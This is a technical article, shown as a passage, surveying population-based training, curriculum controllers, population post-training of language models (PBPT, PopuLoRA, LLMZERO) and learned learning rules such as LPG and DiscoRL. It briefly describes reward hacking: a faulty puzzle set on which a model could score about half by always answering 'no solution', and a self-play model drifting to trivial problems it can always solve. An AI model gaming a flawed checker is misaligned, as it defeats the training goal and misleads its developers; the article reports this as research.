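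On the ant task, the selected networks became wider during training. Large networks can be unstable when they start from random weights, so training them to imitate a smaller network first may allow sizes that would be hard to train directly.

### Agent57 and its choice of settings

A controller can also work within a single agent. Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, describe the first agent to beat a standard human benchmark on all 57 games in a widely used Atari collection. The agent learns 32 policies at once, and each policy has its own pair of settings. One setting, β, is the weight on a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations:

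reward = game points + β × novelty bonus

The other is the discount γ. A reward 1,000 steps away keeps about 90 per cent of its value at γ = 0.9999 but only 0.004 per cent at γ = 0.99. The skiing game needs a high γ because the penalty for missing a gate comes only at the end of the run. Yet a fixed γ of 0.9999 made training unstable across the whole collection.

At the start of each episode, the controller picks one of the 32 pairs, and the agent uses it until the episode ends. The controller picks at random half the time and otherwise applies the upper-confidence rule to the last 160 episodes. Each pair therefore gets an average of only 2.5 random trials per window, so a few unusual episodes can change the ranking.

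Agent57's controller measures a policy's payoff as the number of game points scored in the episode, without the discount or the novelty bonus. This payoff doesn't measure improvement. If a policy explores new rooms but scores no points, its payoff doesn't include what the other policies learn from its experience. Such policies still get some use because the controller makes some choices at random.

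In several games, the controller initially favoured strong novelty bonuses and low discounts, and later moved to weaker bonuses and higher discounts, as one would expect.

Badia and colleagues also gave an older agent, R2D2, a controller that chose only the discount. The number of games on which the agent scored above the human benchmark rose from 52 to 54. On ten especially difficult games, the average score, with each game capped at the human level, rose by almost 20 percentage points. But the new version also learned policies for several discounts at once, which may have helped by itself. Never Give Up, which Agent57 builds on, already learned policies for several discounts and chose among them at random. Adding the controller to an improved version of Never Give Up produced a smaller gain.

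### Choosing what to practise

A controller can also choose the tasks an agent trains on. The sequence of tasks is called a curriculum. In self-play, choosing a task can mean choosing an opponent, as in AlphaStar's league.

Matiisen, Oliver and colleagues (2017), in *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning*, use the slope of the learning curve as the payoff, so the learner practises most where it is improving fastest. Suppose a network is learning to add numbers and its accuracy changes as follows:

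| Task | Accuracy before practice | Accuracy after practice | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-digit numbers | 99% | 99% | 0 points |
| Three-digit numbers | 40% | 52% | 12 points |
| Nine-digit numbers | 0% | 0% | 0 points |

The controller chooses three-digit numbers because the network has already mastered one-digit numbers and nine-digit numbers are still too hard. Choosing by highest or lowest accuracy would instead select one-digit or nine-digit numbers, respectively.

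AlphaStar's weighting *x*(1 − *x*) also avoids opponents that the learner always beats or never beats, but it uses only the current win rate, *x*. In a game of pure chance, the learner would beat every opponent half the time, so every opponent would always get the maximum weight, even though the learner could never improve and its measured progress would average zero.

*Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks* (Graves, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) defines a task's payoff as the progress made divided by the time it takes. If one task reduces the error by 0.06 in three seconds and another by 0.03 in one second, the second has the higher payoff. In some of the paper's experiments, this kind of controller halved the time needed to reach a satisfactory level of performance.

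They also compare ways to measure progress. The one that takes the least compute is to check how much the error falls on the example the network has just trained on. But the network may have memorised the example, so even training on random noise can look like progress. Testing on a fresh example from the same task avoids that bias. Testing on the final target task gives noisy results and shows no progress early in training, though it seems the most direct measure.

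Forgetting is another problem. If practice on three-digit numbers makes the network worse at one-digit numbers, a controller that selects tasks only for improvement won't choose the easier task while accuracy on it falls. Matiisen and colleagues therefore use the absolute value of the slope, so that a task gets more practice when accuracy on it is changing quickly in either direction. This improved almost all of their controllers.

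However, the absolute value also makes noise look like progress. Suppose the network has mastered a task, so its true score no longer changes, but measurement error has a standard deviation of 5 points. The absolute difference between two measured scores will average about 5.6 points, so the task will look more promising than one on which the network steadily gains 3 points per measurement. Fitting a line through ten equally spaced scores reduces the false slope to about 0.4 points per measurement, but the controller then responds more slowly to real changes. Matiisen and colleagues use this kind of line fitting in two of their four controllers.

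*Mastering Rate based Curriculum Learning* (2020) describes two further failures. A nearly mastered task may still show a little progress while a harder task shows none, so the controller stays with the easier task too long. If no task shows progress at the beginning, the controller samples all of them equally. With ten tasks of which only the easiest is within reach, it would waste 90 per cent of the early training.

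The evidence for these controllers is mixed. When the curriculum varied only the maximum number of digits, several of Matiisen and colleagues' controllers beat both random task choice and the best hand-made curriculum for nine-digit addition. When the lengths of the two numbers could vary separately, random choice was competitive and the hand-made curriculum was hard to beat. In a series of Minecraft mazes, an agent trained only on the hardest maze made no progress, while the controller did about as well as a hand-made curriculum. Each comparison used only three repeats.

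### Stopping weak runs

Yu and Zhu distinguish search algorithms from trial schedulers. Successive halving is a scheduler, which sets how long each configuration trains. For example, it might train 16 configurations for one round, then continue the best eight to round 2, the best four to round 4, the best two to round 8 and the winner to round 16. That takes 48 rounds of training in total, while training all 16 to the end would take 256.

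Successive halving works only if early scores predict later ones. Hyperband reduces the risk that they don't by running successive halving several times, sometimes testing many configurations briefly and sometimes testing a few for longer before dropping any. ASHA applies successive halving across many machines without making fast runs wait for slow ones.

Unlike population-based training, these methods don't change a configuration during a run or copy weights from one run to another. They can choose among schedules specified in advance, but can't adjust one in response to what happens. This matters less in image classification, where Parker-Holder and colleagues found that, with four agents, ASHA reached 88.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 87.2 for ordinary population-based training and 89.1 for PB2. On the control tasks with eight agents, ASHA did worse than both.

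### The controllers compared

| Controller | What it chooses | Payoff | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| PB2 | Hyperparameters for agents that have copied another | Change in score since the last round | Quick gains prevent later ones, or there are too few results to fit the model |
| BG-PBT | Hyperparameters and network shapes | Score reached | A new network learns poorly from the old one, or early scores mislead |
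| Pairwise learning | How far to move settings towards those of better agents | Difference in score between agents | The better agent is ahead for reasons unrelated to its settings |
| Agent57's controller | Novelty bonus and discount for each episode | Game points in the episode | A policy helps the others learn but scores few points itself |
| Learning-progress curriculum | The next training task | Fall in error or change in score, sometimes per unit of time | Noise looks like progress, or no task shows any progress |
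| Successive halving and Hyperband | Which runs continue | Score so far | The best configuration starts slowly, or good settings change during training |

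## Does population-based training work for language models?

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It first learns to predict the next token in a huge body of existing text. In a later stage called post-training, developers often use reinforcement learning to make it better at solving problems. This stage also has many settings, and a bad choice can make the model's performance collapse. Even so, few people used population-based training on language models before 2026. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, by Yixuan Even Xu and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Apple, is one of the first systematic studies.

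### Rewards that a program can check

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the language model is the agent, each token is an action, and a program checks the finished answer. The program might compare a mathematical answer with the known solution or run a piece of code against a set of tests. *DéjàQ* (2026), which concerns machine-made practice problems, writes the goal as maximising the average of

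*r*(*x*, *y*) − β × *D*

Here *r* is 1 if the checker accepts answer *y* to problem *x* and 0 if it doesn't. *D* measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, and β sets the size of the penalty for that change. Some researchers set β to zero, so the model is trained only to give correct answers.

The model usually makes several attempts at each problem, and training compares their rewards. One common method subtracts the average reward of the other attempts from each attempt's own. If two of eight attempts are correct, each correct one gets 1 − 1/7 = 0.86 and each wrong one gets 0 − 2/7 = −0.29. Training then makes the tokens of the correct attempts more likely and those of the wrong ones less likely. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

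The checker has to be right. Xu and colleagues found errors in Enigmata, a published collection of logic puzzles that they used for training, and repaired the data before their main experiments. Of 6,024 sliding-tile boards, 3,070 had no solution, so a model could get about half the score on that puzzle by always answering "no solution". Selection would not have removed this trick, because it would have ranked the learners on the same faulty puzzles.

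### Why adapters make populations affordable

A population of language models would ordinarily need a full copy of the weights for each member. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids this by freezing the original weights and training a small addition. For a weight matrix *W*, the model uses

*W* + *BA*ᵀ

where *A* and *B* are two narrow matrices, and training changes only these. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 32, *A* and *B* have 4,096 rows and 32 columns each, or 262,144 numbers together, which is one sixty-fourth as many. The complete set of these additions is an adapter.

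*PopuLoRA* (Creus Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues, 2026) says a base model takes up tens of gigabytes and an adapter tens of megabytes. Eight copies of a 20-gigabyte model would take up 160 gigabytes, while one copy with eight 50-megabyte adapters would take up 20.4 gigabytes. Copying a better agent also requires moving much less data, because only the adapter has to be copied. One machine can generate answers for several adapters at once, since most of the calculation uses the same frozen weights.

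Adapters don't reduce the number of attempts each learner needs, and on long reasoning problems those attempts can take much of the training time. Xu and colleagues used adapters but still gave each learner its own four GPUs.

### Adapting the 2017 method

PBPT, the post-training method of Xu and colleagues, builds on the robot-hand system, in which each agent reads a shared folder and makes its own decisions. Most of PBPT's changes to that system address problems that are worse with language models. The main experiments used eight learners.

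PBPT compares learners at equal accumulated running time because their settings affect how fast they train. A learner that makes sixteen attempts per problem needs much longer for each update than one that makes four, so comparing learners after the same number of updates would ignore large differences in computation. Comparing their latest scores would favour learners that had run for longer. If learner A scores 62 per cent after ten hours and learner B scores 66 per cent after fourteen, PBPT compares A's score with the last one B had recorded by its own tenth hour. A learner that copies another keeps its own running-time count.

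Scores are also noisy, because checking many long answers is expensive and the researchers keep the validation sets small. (Validation problems guide selection, and separate test problems serve only for reporting.) Ordinary truncation would replace the bottom agents however small their deficit and soon make the population uniform. PBPT considers changing only learners in the bottom quarter, and what happens to them depends on how far they trail the best one:

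threshold for replacing = max(*s*, 5% of the best score)

threshold for mutating = max(0.1*s*, 2% of the best score)

where *s* is the standard deviation of the learners' scores. If the best learner scores 70 and *s* is 2, the thresholds are 3.5 and 1.4 points. A bottom-quarter learner with 69 points continues unchanged. One with 67.5 keeps its weights but gets altered settings, and one with 64 copies a better learner and then alters its settings.

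These thresholds reduce needless copying but probably don't eliminate it. The Enigmata validation set has 229 puzzles, and each learner answers every puzzle twice. At 75 per cent accuracy, the standard error is about two percentage points. If the errors were independent, the best of eight equally good learners would typically appear almost six points ahead of the worst, which is enough to trigger a replacement. The gap in practice should be smaller because all learners answer the same puzzles.

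A learner due for replacement gets a donor chosen at random from the three best current learners and up to ten older records that score at least as well as the current best. The older records let the population recover if all its members have got worse. The learner copies the donor's weights, but for each hyperparameter it keeps its own value or takes the donor's with equal probability, which is called crossover.

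Mutation then changes each setting with a one-in-five probability. It multiplies or divides a numerical setting by a random factor between 1.1 and 1.5, and switches a categorical setting to another option. The 2017 experiments tuned only a few numbers, whereas the Enigmata population could change about twenty settings, including which of two learning algorithms to use. It could also change 35 weights that determined how often each kind of puzzle came up.

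### Eight learners against eight separate runs

Xu and colleagues compared PBPT with eight independent runs on four collections of tasks. Enigmata contains logic puzzles such as Sudoku, and Nemotron mixes science questions, competition mathematics, programming and instruction following. In Gaia2 and AppWorld, the model acts as an assistant that uses email, calendars, shopping and other applications. They trained versions of Qwen3.5 with four billion weights, except on Gaia2 and in a second Nemotron experiment, where the models had nine billion. Each method used the same total compute, which was 2,112 processor-hours per experiment, or 2,880 on Gaia2.

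The table gives the percentage of test tasks solved, averaged over the last fifth of training. The "chosen" learner is the one with the best validation score:

| Tasks | Average of eight: separate runs | Average of eight: PBPT | Chosen learner: separate runs | Chosen learner: PBPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enigmata | 75.4 | 77.6 | 78.0 | 78.1 |
| Nemotron, 4 billion weights | 49.3 | 60.6 | 56.8 | 62.0 |
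| Nemotron, 9 billion weights | 55.0 | 63.8 | 59.4 | 64.1 |
| AppWorld, normal | 77.0 | 84.7 | 78.5 | 86.9 |
| AppWorld, harder | 56.8 | 63.2 | 68.4 | 64.2 |

On Gaia2, Xu and colleagues show learning curves instead of final figures, and the population's average stays above that of the separate runs.

The averages overstate PBPT's benefit to someone who needs only one model, because copying strong learners' weights into weak ones raises the average almost automatically. Comparing the chosen learners is fairer. By that measure, PBPT gained about 5 points on Nemotron and 8 on the normal AppWorld tasks, gained almost nothing on Enigmata, and lost 4 points on the harder AppWorld tasks. AppWorld's validation set has only 55 tasks, so the choice of learner there depends heavily on luck.

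The second baseline is a form of random search, in which eight learners started with the same varied settings as the PBPT population but trained separately. On Nemotron, they averaged only 45.9, but the chosen learner scored 60.0. PBPT's chosen learner scored 62.0, and 60.1 when Xu and colleagues repeated the whole run with a new random seed. On Nemotron, PBPT therefore mainly made a good result more reliable. On the normal AppWorld tasks, it beat random search by much more, 86.9 to 72.8.

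The researchers had tuned the starting settings by hand, using trial runs that don't count towards either budget. This made the separate runs a stronger baseline than untuned runs would have been, but PBPT started from the same settings and so benefited too.

### Starting from bad settings

PBPT should help most where nobody has done this tuning. To test that, Xu and colleagues started Enigmata training with settings that looked plausible but were too aggressive. They doubled the learning rate, reused each batch of answers four times instead of twice and allowed larger changes per update. They also trained a version that copied learners but never changed their settings. The average test scores were:

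| Method | Tuned starting settings | Poor starting settings |
|---|---|---|
| Separate runs | 75.4 | 40.9 |
| Copying only | 77.7 | 70.1 |
| Copying and mutation | 77.6 | 76.4 |

With good starting settings, mutation did not measurably improve the average. With poor ones, copying alone prevented most of the collapse, and adding mutation prevented nearly all of the rest. By the end, the typical learning rate had fallen from 0.0001 to 0.000027, and the typical number of attempts per problem had risen from four to ten.

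The separate runs improved at first and then got worse. In practice, anyone watching the scores would have stopped them early and kept the best weights, so the final gap overstates the benefit of using a population. The researchers also made mutation more frequent and stronger for this test, with factors of up to 2.5.

Mutation without copying did poorly, averaging 52.2 on Nemotron against 60.6 for full PBPT. Doulazmi and colleagues likewise found, on simulated bodies, that much of the benefit came from spreading the weights of successful runs. Xu and colleagues also took the typical settings at the end of the Nemotron run and used them from the start to train eight new learners, which beat the original separate runs but not PBPT. Like the similar experiment of 2017, this does not show how well the best fixed settings from a long search would have done.

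Doubling the population to sixteen learners raised the highest test score on Enigmata from 79.4 to 81.0. That took twice the computation, and part of the gain is probably luck, because the highest score was picked from twice as many learners.

### Problems that a model sets itself

PBPT's learners practise on problems that people have collected. *Absolute Zero* (2025) replaces these with self-play, in which one model both sets and solves problems about short Python programs. Given some earlier examples, the model proposes a new program and an input. A Python interpreter runs the program and rejects it if it fails or gives inconsistent results. Otherwise, it records the correct output. The same model then tries to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or reconstruct the program from examples.

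When Creus Castanyer and colleagues trained a model in this way, it drifted towards problems it could already solve. Its success rate rose until it was nearly perfect, while its programs became simpler by four measures of complexity, including length and depth of nesting. One program from step 100, which the researchers picked as the most trivial valid example, just multiplied a number by three.

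This drift happened even though the model received a higher reward for setting problems that it then failed to solve. Creus Castanyer and colleagues blame the use of one network for both roles, which lets it settle on problems that it can reliably write and answer. The rewards may also contribute. Once the model solves almost everything, every valid problem gets a reward close to 0 and every invalid one gets −1, so the strongest remaining pressure is towards programs that are certain to run, and simple programs are the safest choice.

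### Teachers and students

PopuLoRA divides the two roles between separate adapters on the same frozen model, a version of Qwen2.5-Coder with seven billion weights. In the main experiment, four teachers set problems and four students solve them. A student's reward for each attempt is

- +1 for a correct answer,
- −0.5 for a wrong answer in the right format,
- −1 for an answer in the wrong format.

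If ρ is the share of the student's attempts that succeed, the teacher's reward for the problem is

- −1 if the program is invalid,
- 0 if no attempt succeeds,
- 1 − ρ otherwise.

One teacher wrote a program that sorts a list of numbers and adds to each number the sum of its digits. For the input [21, 4] the correct output is [8, 24]. Suppose a student makes eight attempts, of which two are correct, five are wrong and one is in the wrong format. The student's average reward is (2 × 1 − 5 × 0.5 − 1)/8 = −0.19. The teacher's reward is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. The teacher's reward would have been zero if all eight attempts had been correct or if none had.

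The zero for unsolved problems keeps teachers from asking the impossible. If a student solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, the teacher's expected reward for a valid problem is

(1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*)⁸

This comes to 0.29 for *p* = 0.05, 0.65 for *p* = 0.26 and 0.10 for *p* = 0.9. The maximum is at about *p* = 0.26, so the formula favors problems that the student gets right roughly one time in four.

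Each adapter has a skill rating and an estimate of that rating's uncertainty. The system uses the ratings to pair teachers with students of similar strength, through the same kind of prioritised opponent sampling as AlphaStar's league. Every ten steps, it also replaces the teacher and the student with the lowest cautious skill estimates, calculated as the rating minus a multiple of its uncertainty. An adapter with few results can therefore be replaced even if its rating is decent.

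The replacement is a child of one or two highly rated adapters. With one parent, the system adds random noise to the parent's weights or removes some of their components. With two, it might take each layer from one parent or the other. In separate tests, such children caught up with their parents within 10 to 20 steps of further training. A new adapter may therefore face the next round of selection before it has caught up.

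PopuLoRA's explore step changes weights, but every adapter keeps the same learning rate and other hyperparameters throughout. The outer loop therefore affects only which weights survive and, through the teachers, what the students practise on.

### Did the population make the difference?

Creus Castanyer and colleagues compared the population with a single adapter that set and solved its own problems. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming-contest problems, the population averaged 27.0 per cent, compared with 17.3 for the single adapter. The population led by about two points on two easier programming tests. It also averaged 38.2 over seven mathematics tests, compared with 34.1 for the single adapter, although neither had been trained on mathematics.

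A more detailed table in the appendix gives somewhat different scores, and there the single model is ahead on two of the seven mathematics tests. The table also covers other population sizes. For the students, the percentages are:

| Training | LiveCodeBench | Mathematics average | All ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (frozen model) | 14.3 | 32.3 | 38.8 |
| Single self-playing model | 16.5 | 37.1 | 42.3 |
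| One teacher, one student | 17.3 | 40.4 | 45.4 |
| Four teachers, four students | 27.4 | 39.8 | 45.5 |
| Eight teachers, eight students (half the steps) | 20.9 | 36.4 | 42.5 |

Overall, one pair did as well as four on the ten tests, and it was enough to prevent the drift to trivial problems. Creus Castanyer and colleagues conclude that separating the roles is the main cause of the improvement. The main evidence for a larger population is from LiveCodeBench, where four pairs gained ten points over one. The experiments with different population sizes can't show whether breeding and replacing adapters helped, because larger populations also provide more varied partners.

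### What "per-adapter compute-matched" leaves out

In the comparison between PopuLoRA and the single model, each of PopuLoRA's eight adapters made as many attempts and received as many updates as the single model, so the population had eight times as many of both in total.

| | Single model | Four teachers, four students |
|---|---|---|
| Adapters | 1 | 8 |
| Updates over all adapters | 200 | 1,600 |
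| Hours on the same eight processors | 61 | 80 |
| Processor-hours | 488 | 640 |

The running times differ by only 31 per cent because the adapters share the frozen model's calculations. But the single model could have used the extra 19 hours for about 60 more steps, or trained on larger batches of problems, which would have used the machine more efficiently. The researchers could also have trained eight single models side by side and kept the best. These alternatives might not help a model that has run out of hard problems, but without them the results can't separate the benefit of having several agents from the benefit of eight times as much practice.

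Counting the kinds of problem each method produced has the same weakness. Four teachers write four times as many problems as one, so they would produce more kinds even if each teacher's problems were no more varied than the single teacher's.

### A language model as the selector

An agent built on a language model can also take over the outer loop. *LLMZERO* (Fang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system from Amazon, in which Claude Opus 4.5 made the decisions in the main experiments. Unlike agents that edit their own code, this one changes only how another model is trained.

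LLMZERO builds a tree in which each node is one phase of training. It uses a variant of the upper-confidence rule to pick a node to continue from. The agent then reads that phase's scores and learning curves, writes a diagnosis, proposes new settings and chooses the checkpoint to resume from. During training, a second agent checks the curves every 15 minutes and stops runs that seem unlikely to beat the best so far. It stopped 62 per cent of runs. The search runs one phase after another, so it needs no population.

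In the best strategy for a set of music-theory questions, the model answered 70 per cent of the validation questions correctly after the first phase. The agent then lowered the learning rate and raised the penalty for moving away from the reference model, and the score fell to 67.2 per cent. The agent judged these settings too cautious and reversed most of the changes. The score rose to 83 per cent in the third phase and 87 per cent after the final one. Ordinary population-based training might have dropped this strategy after the second phase. However, the third phase lasted 100 steps and the first two only 20 each, so longer training may account for part of the gain.

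Fang and colleagues trained Qwen3 with four billion weights on four sets of questions. They compared LLMZERO with a fixed recipe, eight random configurations and a more freely acting Claude agent that planned its own work:

| Test score (%) | Untrained | Fixed recipe | Random search | Free agent | LLMZERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 16.9 | 33.0 | 39.4 | 37.0 | 40.5 |
| Biomedical papers | 31.6 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 40.2 | 42.6 |
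| Music theory | 51.4 | 65.8 | 74.4 | 80.0 | 82.2 |
| General science | 53.6 | 53.2 | 55.8 | 56.6 | 58.5 |

LLMZERO had the highest score in every row, but several of its leads were only one to three points, and the standard error of a single score is about two points with 500 test questions. LLMZERO and the random search used similar amounts of computation. The free agent had fewer than 700 processor-hours per task, compared with 4,159 to 10,013 for LLMZERO, because its calls to Claude cost far more ($3,545 in total against $48). After only its first eight attempts, LLMZERO still scored slightly higher than the free agent on all four tasks, but lower than random search in chemistry.

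A fixed schedule sometimes did just as well. Fang and colleagues took the settings that LLMZERO had found for music theory and applied them, phase by phase, to the other tasks. These settings scored 41.3 in chemistry, higher than LLMZERO's own search for that task, and 58.3 in general science, but only 36.2 on the biomedical papers.

The choice of agent made a large difference in a smaller experiment, which trained a model with 0.6 billion weights. The trained model scored 61.5 per cent with Claude Opus 4.8 as the agent, 55.5 with the weaker Sonnet 4.6, and 39.5 with Haiku 4.5. Ordinary training without any search scored 44.0, higher than the Haiku run. When Opus had only the reward and no other measurements, the score fell to 49.5. A better language model can therefore be a better selector, at least on this one task with 200 test questions.

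Fang and colleagues did not compare LLMZERO with population-based training. A population of eight workers, each with their usual 32 processors, would have needed 256 processors at once. Xu and colleagues, who did train populations, made preliminary attempts to let a language-model agent decide which learners to copy and what to change, but found such systems fragile and very sensitive to the wording of the instructions.

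### Beyond nine billion weights

The largest model in any of these experiments had nine billion weights. On Nemotron, PBPT's chosen learner led by 5.2 points with four billion weights and by 4.7 with nine billion, so most of its advantage remained at the larger size. Two sizes on one set of tasks are too few to predict whether the advantage would hold for a model many times larger.

Xu and colleagues compared eight cooperating learners with eight separate ones. A company whose main training run already uses most of its processors would instead have to compare eight learners with one run that has eight times the computation, and nobody has published that comparison for any of the three methods. Populations of small models could still be useful if the schedules they find carry over to a large one. However, the music-theory schedule carried over unevenly even between tasks for the same model,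 and none of the experiments transferred a schedule to a larger model.

All three methods also trained adapters, which limit how much a model can change. If a developer trains all the weights instead, each learner needs its own full copy of the model, and the savings in memory and copying disappear. Selection may also be harder with larger models, because their tasks often take longer to complete and check. If the developer runs fewer evaluations as a result, they will copy more learners that scored well by luck.

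## Can the learning rule be learned as well as its settings?

The selectors and controllers described so far adjust the numbers in an update rule that people wrote. In plain gradient descent, the learning rate is the only such number. *VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) replaces the hand-written rule with a neural network, which has far more parameters. The network takes inputs such as the gradient, the current weights and the training error, and outputs a change to each weight. Randomly multiplying each of thousands of parameters by 0.8 or 1.2 will rarely improve a rule, so the outer loop needs a way to estimate which direction to move each one.

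### Differentiating through an update

A meta-gradient gives that direction. It is the slope of the error after an update with respect to the settings of that update. Take again a network with one weight *w* and an error of *w*². With a learning rate of α, one training step gives

*w*′ = *w* − α × 2*w*

The new error is (*w*′)², and by the chain rule its slope with respect to α is

2*w*′ × (−2*w*)

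If *w* is 1 and α is 0.1, then *w*′ is 0.8 and the slope is 1.6 × (−2) = −3.2. The slope is negative, so a higher learning rate would have reduced the error further. The outer loop can now take its own gradient step. With an outer learning rate of 0.01, it raises α by 0.032, and the next two steps go as follows:

| Step | Learning rate | Weight before | Weight after | Meta-gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
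| 1 | 0.100 | 1.000 | 0.800 | −3.20 |
| 2 | 0.132 | 0.800 | 0.589 | −1.88 |
| 3 | 0.151 | 0.589 | 0.411 | −0.97 |

With α fixed at 0.1, the weight would still be 0.512 after three steps. The method also corrects a learning rate that is too high. At α = 0.6, the first step overshoots to −0.2, the slope becomes +0.8, and the outer loop lowers α. But someone still has to choose the outer learning rate.

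In reinforcement learning, researchers first used meta-gradients to adjust parts of a human-written learning rule while a single agent trained. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) lists the discount factor, internal rewards and training targets among those parts.

### How do meta-gradients compare with selection?

Selection has to train several agents to find out which settings are better, but it can handle choices that have no gradient, such as which of two algorithms to use. A meta-gradient gives a direction for adjusting every parameter from a single run, but the computer must keep a record of each update that it differentiates through. *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation* (Kemaev, Calian and colleagues, 2025) reduced the memory and time this takes. Its tests covered models with 57 to 306 million weights and differentiated through two, four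 or eight updates, while a full training run has thousands.

Both methods suffer from noise, but for different reasons. Selection tends to keep lucky agents. Meta-gradients become unreliable over long runs because each update multiplies the effect of the ones before it. In the one-weight example, the slope after *N* steps from *w* = 1 is

−4*N* × (1 − 2α)^(2*N* − 1)

After 50 steps, this slope is about −0.00000005 at α = 0.1 and about 14 billion at α = 1.1. An outer loop that follows such slopes will hardly move in the first case and jump wildly in the second.

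Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2020), in *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute*, avoid the problem with evolution strategies, a method that estimates the slope without differentiating through the updates. For a rule with parameters θ, it averages many estimates of the form

[*L*(θ + σε) − *L*(θ − σε)] / (2σ) × ε

where *L* is the error that training reaches, ε is a random direction and σ is the size of the change. Each estimate needs two training runs, one with the rule shifted slightly in a random direction and one with it shifted the opposite way. Like selection, this uses only scores. Unlike selection, it combines the results of all the runs into one step instead of keeping the winner. The averaging also smooths out sudden jumps in the results. The price is a great many runs, which the 2020 project spread over 1,024 machines.

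Meta-gradients, like greedy populations, can favour short-term gains and lower the learning rate too soon. In *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, Wu, Ren and Liao (2018) found that an outer loop with a 100-step horizon set learning rates several orders of magnitude too low.

Looking further ahead doesn't always help. *Scalable One-Pass Optimisation of High-Dimensional Weight-Update Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation*, a 2021 paper, shortened training to 200 or 1,000 updates so that it could differentiate through the whole run. Final results improved substantially on small numerical data sets but were much the same on Fashion-MNIST's pictures of clothes. One suggested reason is that training on more complicated data gets stuck at equally good solutions whether the outer loop considers the whole run or only a few updates.

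### Learned Policy Gradient

Reinforcement learning rules usually specify what the agent should predict as well as how it should act. AlphaZero's designers, for instance, chose to have the network predict the final result. With their Learned Policy Gradient (LPG) method, Oh, Hessel and colleagues wanted the outer loop to find a useful prediction itself. The LPG agent outputs action probabilities and a list *y* of 30 numbers between 0 and 1 with no predefined meaning.

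For each step of the agent's experience, the rule takes in:

- the reward and the discount factor,
- whether the episode has ended,
- the probability the agent gave to the action it chose,
- the lists *y* for the current situation and the next one.

The rule is a neural network that reads this record backwards, from the latest step to the earliest. It outputs a number π̂ and a target list ŷ. The agent's weights then move in the direction

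π̂ × (slope of the log-probability of the chosen action) − α_y × (slope of the distance between *y* and ŷ)

where α_y sets the strength of the second part. A positive π̂ makes the action more likely next time and a negative one makes it less likely. The target ŷ changes what the agent predicts. Jackson, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design*, describe this as a generalisation of actor-critic methods, in which one output chooses actions and another forecasts reward.

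The rule never receives the screen image or the names of the actions, so it can train agents in environments that look nothing alike. The training environments were fifteen toy problems. Ten were grids where agents collected good objects and avoided bad ones, and five were chains of choices in which only the first choice determined the final reward. Many agents trained at once, each in its own environment but all with the same rule. After every few updates, the outer loop estimated how a change to the rule would have affected each updated agent's reward, averaged these estimates, called meta-gradients, and adjusted the rule. When an agent's lifetime ended, a new one with fresh weights replaced it.

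The agents updated after every 20 moves, but many episodes lasted hundreds, so the rule could do well only if *y* carried information about later rewards. A small network could indeed work out an agent's expected future reward from *y* alone, almost as accurately as a standard method predicts it. The same list also gave good forecasts over shorter horizons, which a single forecast does not. A second version of LPG used a human-designed forecast of future reward instead of *y*, and it did much worse.

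On most of the toy problems, LPG trained better agents than A2C, a standard human-written algorithm. Junhyuk Oh, Matteo Hessel and colleagues then used the unchanged rule to train new agents on Atari games. The agents beat the human benchmark on 14 games, although none of the toy problems resembled an Atari game. A2C was still better overall on Atari. Training the rule on more toy problems improved the Atari results, and the chains of choices helped especially.

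People still designed the fifteen problems, wrote the policy-gradient method that trained the rule, and chose the agents' hyperparameters by hand for each new set of games. During the rule's training, a bandit controller set these hyperparameters for each environment, because a learning rate that was too high in one environment and too low in another gave the outer loop contradictory signals.

### DiscoRL

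DeepMind expanded the idea considerably in DiscoRL. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) describe it in *disco rl*, which accompanies an article in *Nature*. The agents again make predictions that have no fixed meaning. A shared meta-network takes in their actions, rewards and predictions and outputs targets for both the predictions and the action probabilities. Hundreds of agents trained in parallel, each in its own environment, and meta-gradients from all of them improved the meta-network.

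The agents in this population all use the same learning rule, and each provides evidence about how to change it. Unlike in population-based training, no agent copies another.

DeepMind published results for two versions of the rule:

| Rule | Environments used to discover it | Environments used only for testing |
|---|---|---|
| Disco57 | 57 Atari games | ProcGen, DMLab-30, Crafter, NetHack, Sokoban |
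| Disco103 | The same games plus ProcGen and DMLab-30 | Crafter, NetHack, Sokoban |

ProcGen is a set of games with randomly generated levels, and DMLab-30 is a set of three-dimensional tasks. Each test used the fixed rule to train new agents from scratch. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues report that DiscoRL beat or came close to the best existing methods on several hard benchmarks. The Atari results are weaker evidence that the rule is general, because the outer loop had improved it on those same games. The rule also worked in environments that were not used to discover it, with different images and actions, and for agents larger than those used in its discovery, which is stronger evidence. More varied environments also produced better rules. Some of the agents' predictions turned out to concern large rewards in the near future and how random their own later actions would be.

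Gaspard (2026) reports how much computation it took to find the rule in *GREMLIN*, a small follow-up study. Disco57 reached its best form after about 600 million steps in each game, or 34.2 billion in total. Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 cores of Google's TPU chips, which would be 14 years on a single core. DeepMind released Disco103 publicly, so anyone can now train agents with it without repeating the search.

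### What outside tests of DiscoRL found

Gaspard also tried to discover a rule with much less computation, using random neural networks as the training games. These networks determined how each game's state changed and which actions earned rewards. The project chose sixteen games in which a standard learner could beat simple patterns of moves. The discovery run used 225 million steps, about a 150th of Disco57's total. Five new agents per method then trained for four million steps on each of six human-designed tasks:

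| Task | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a jointed pendulum | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| Lunar lander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

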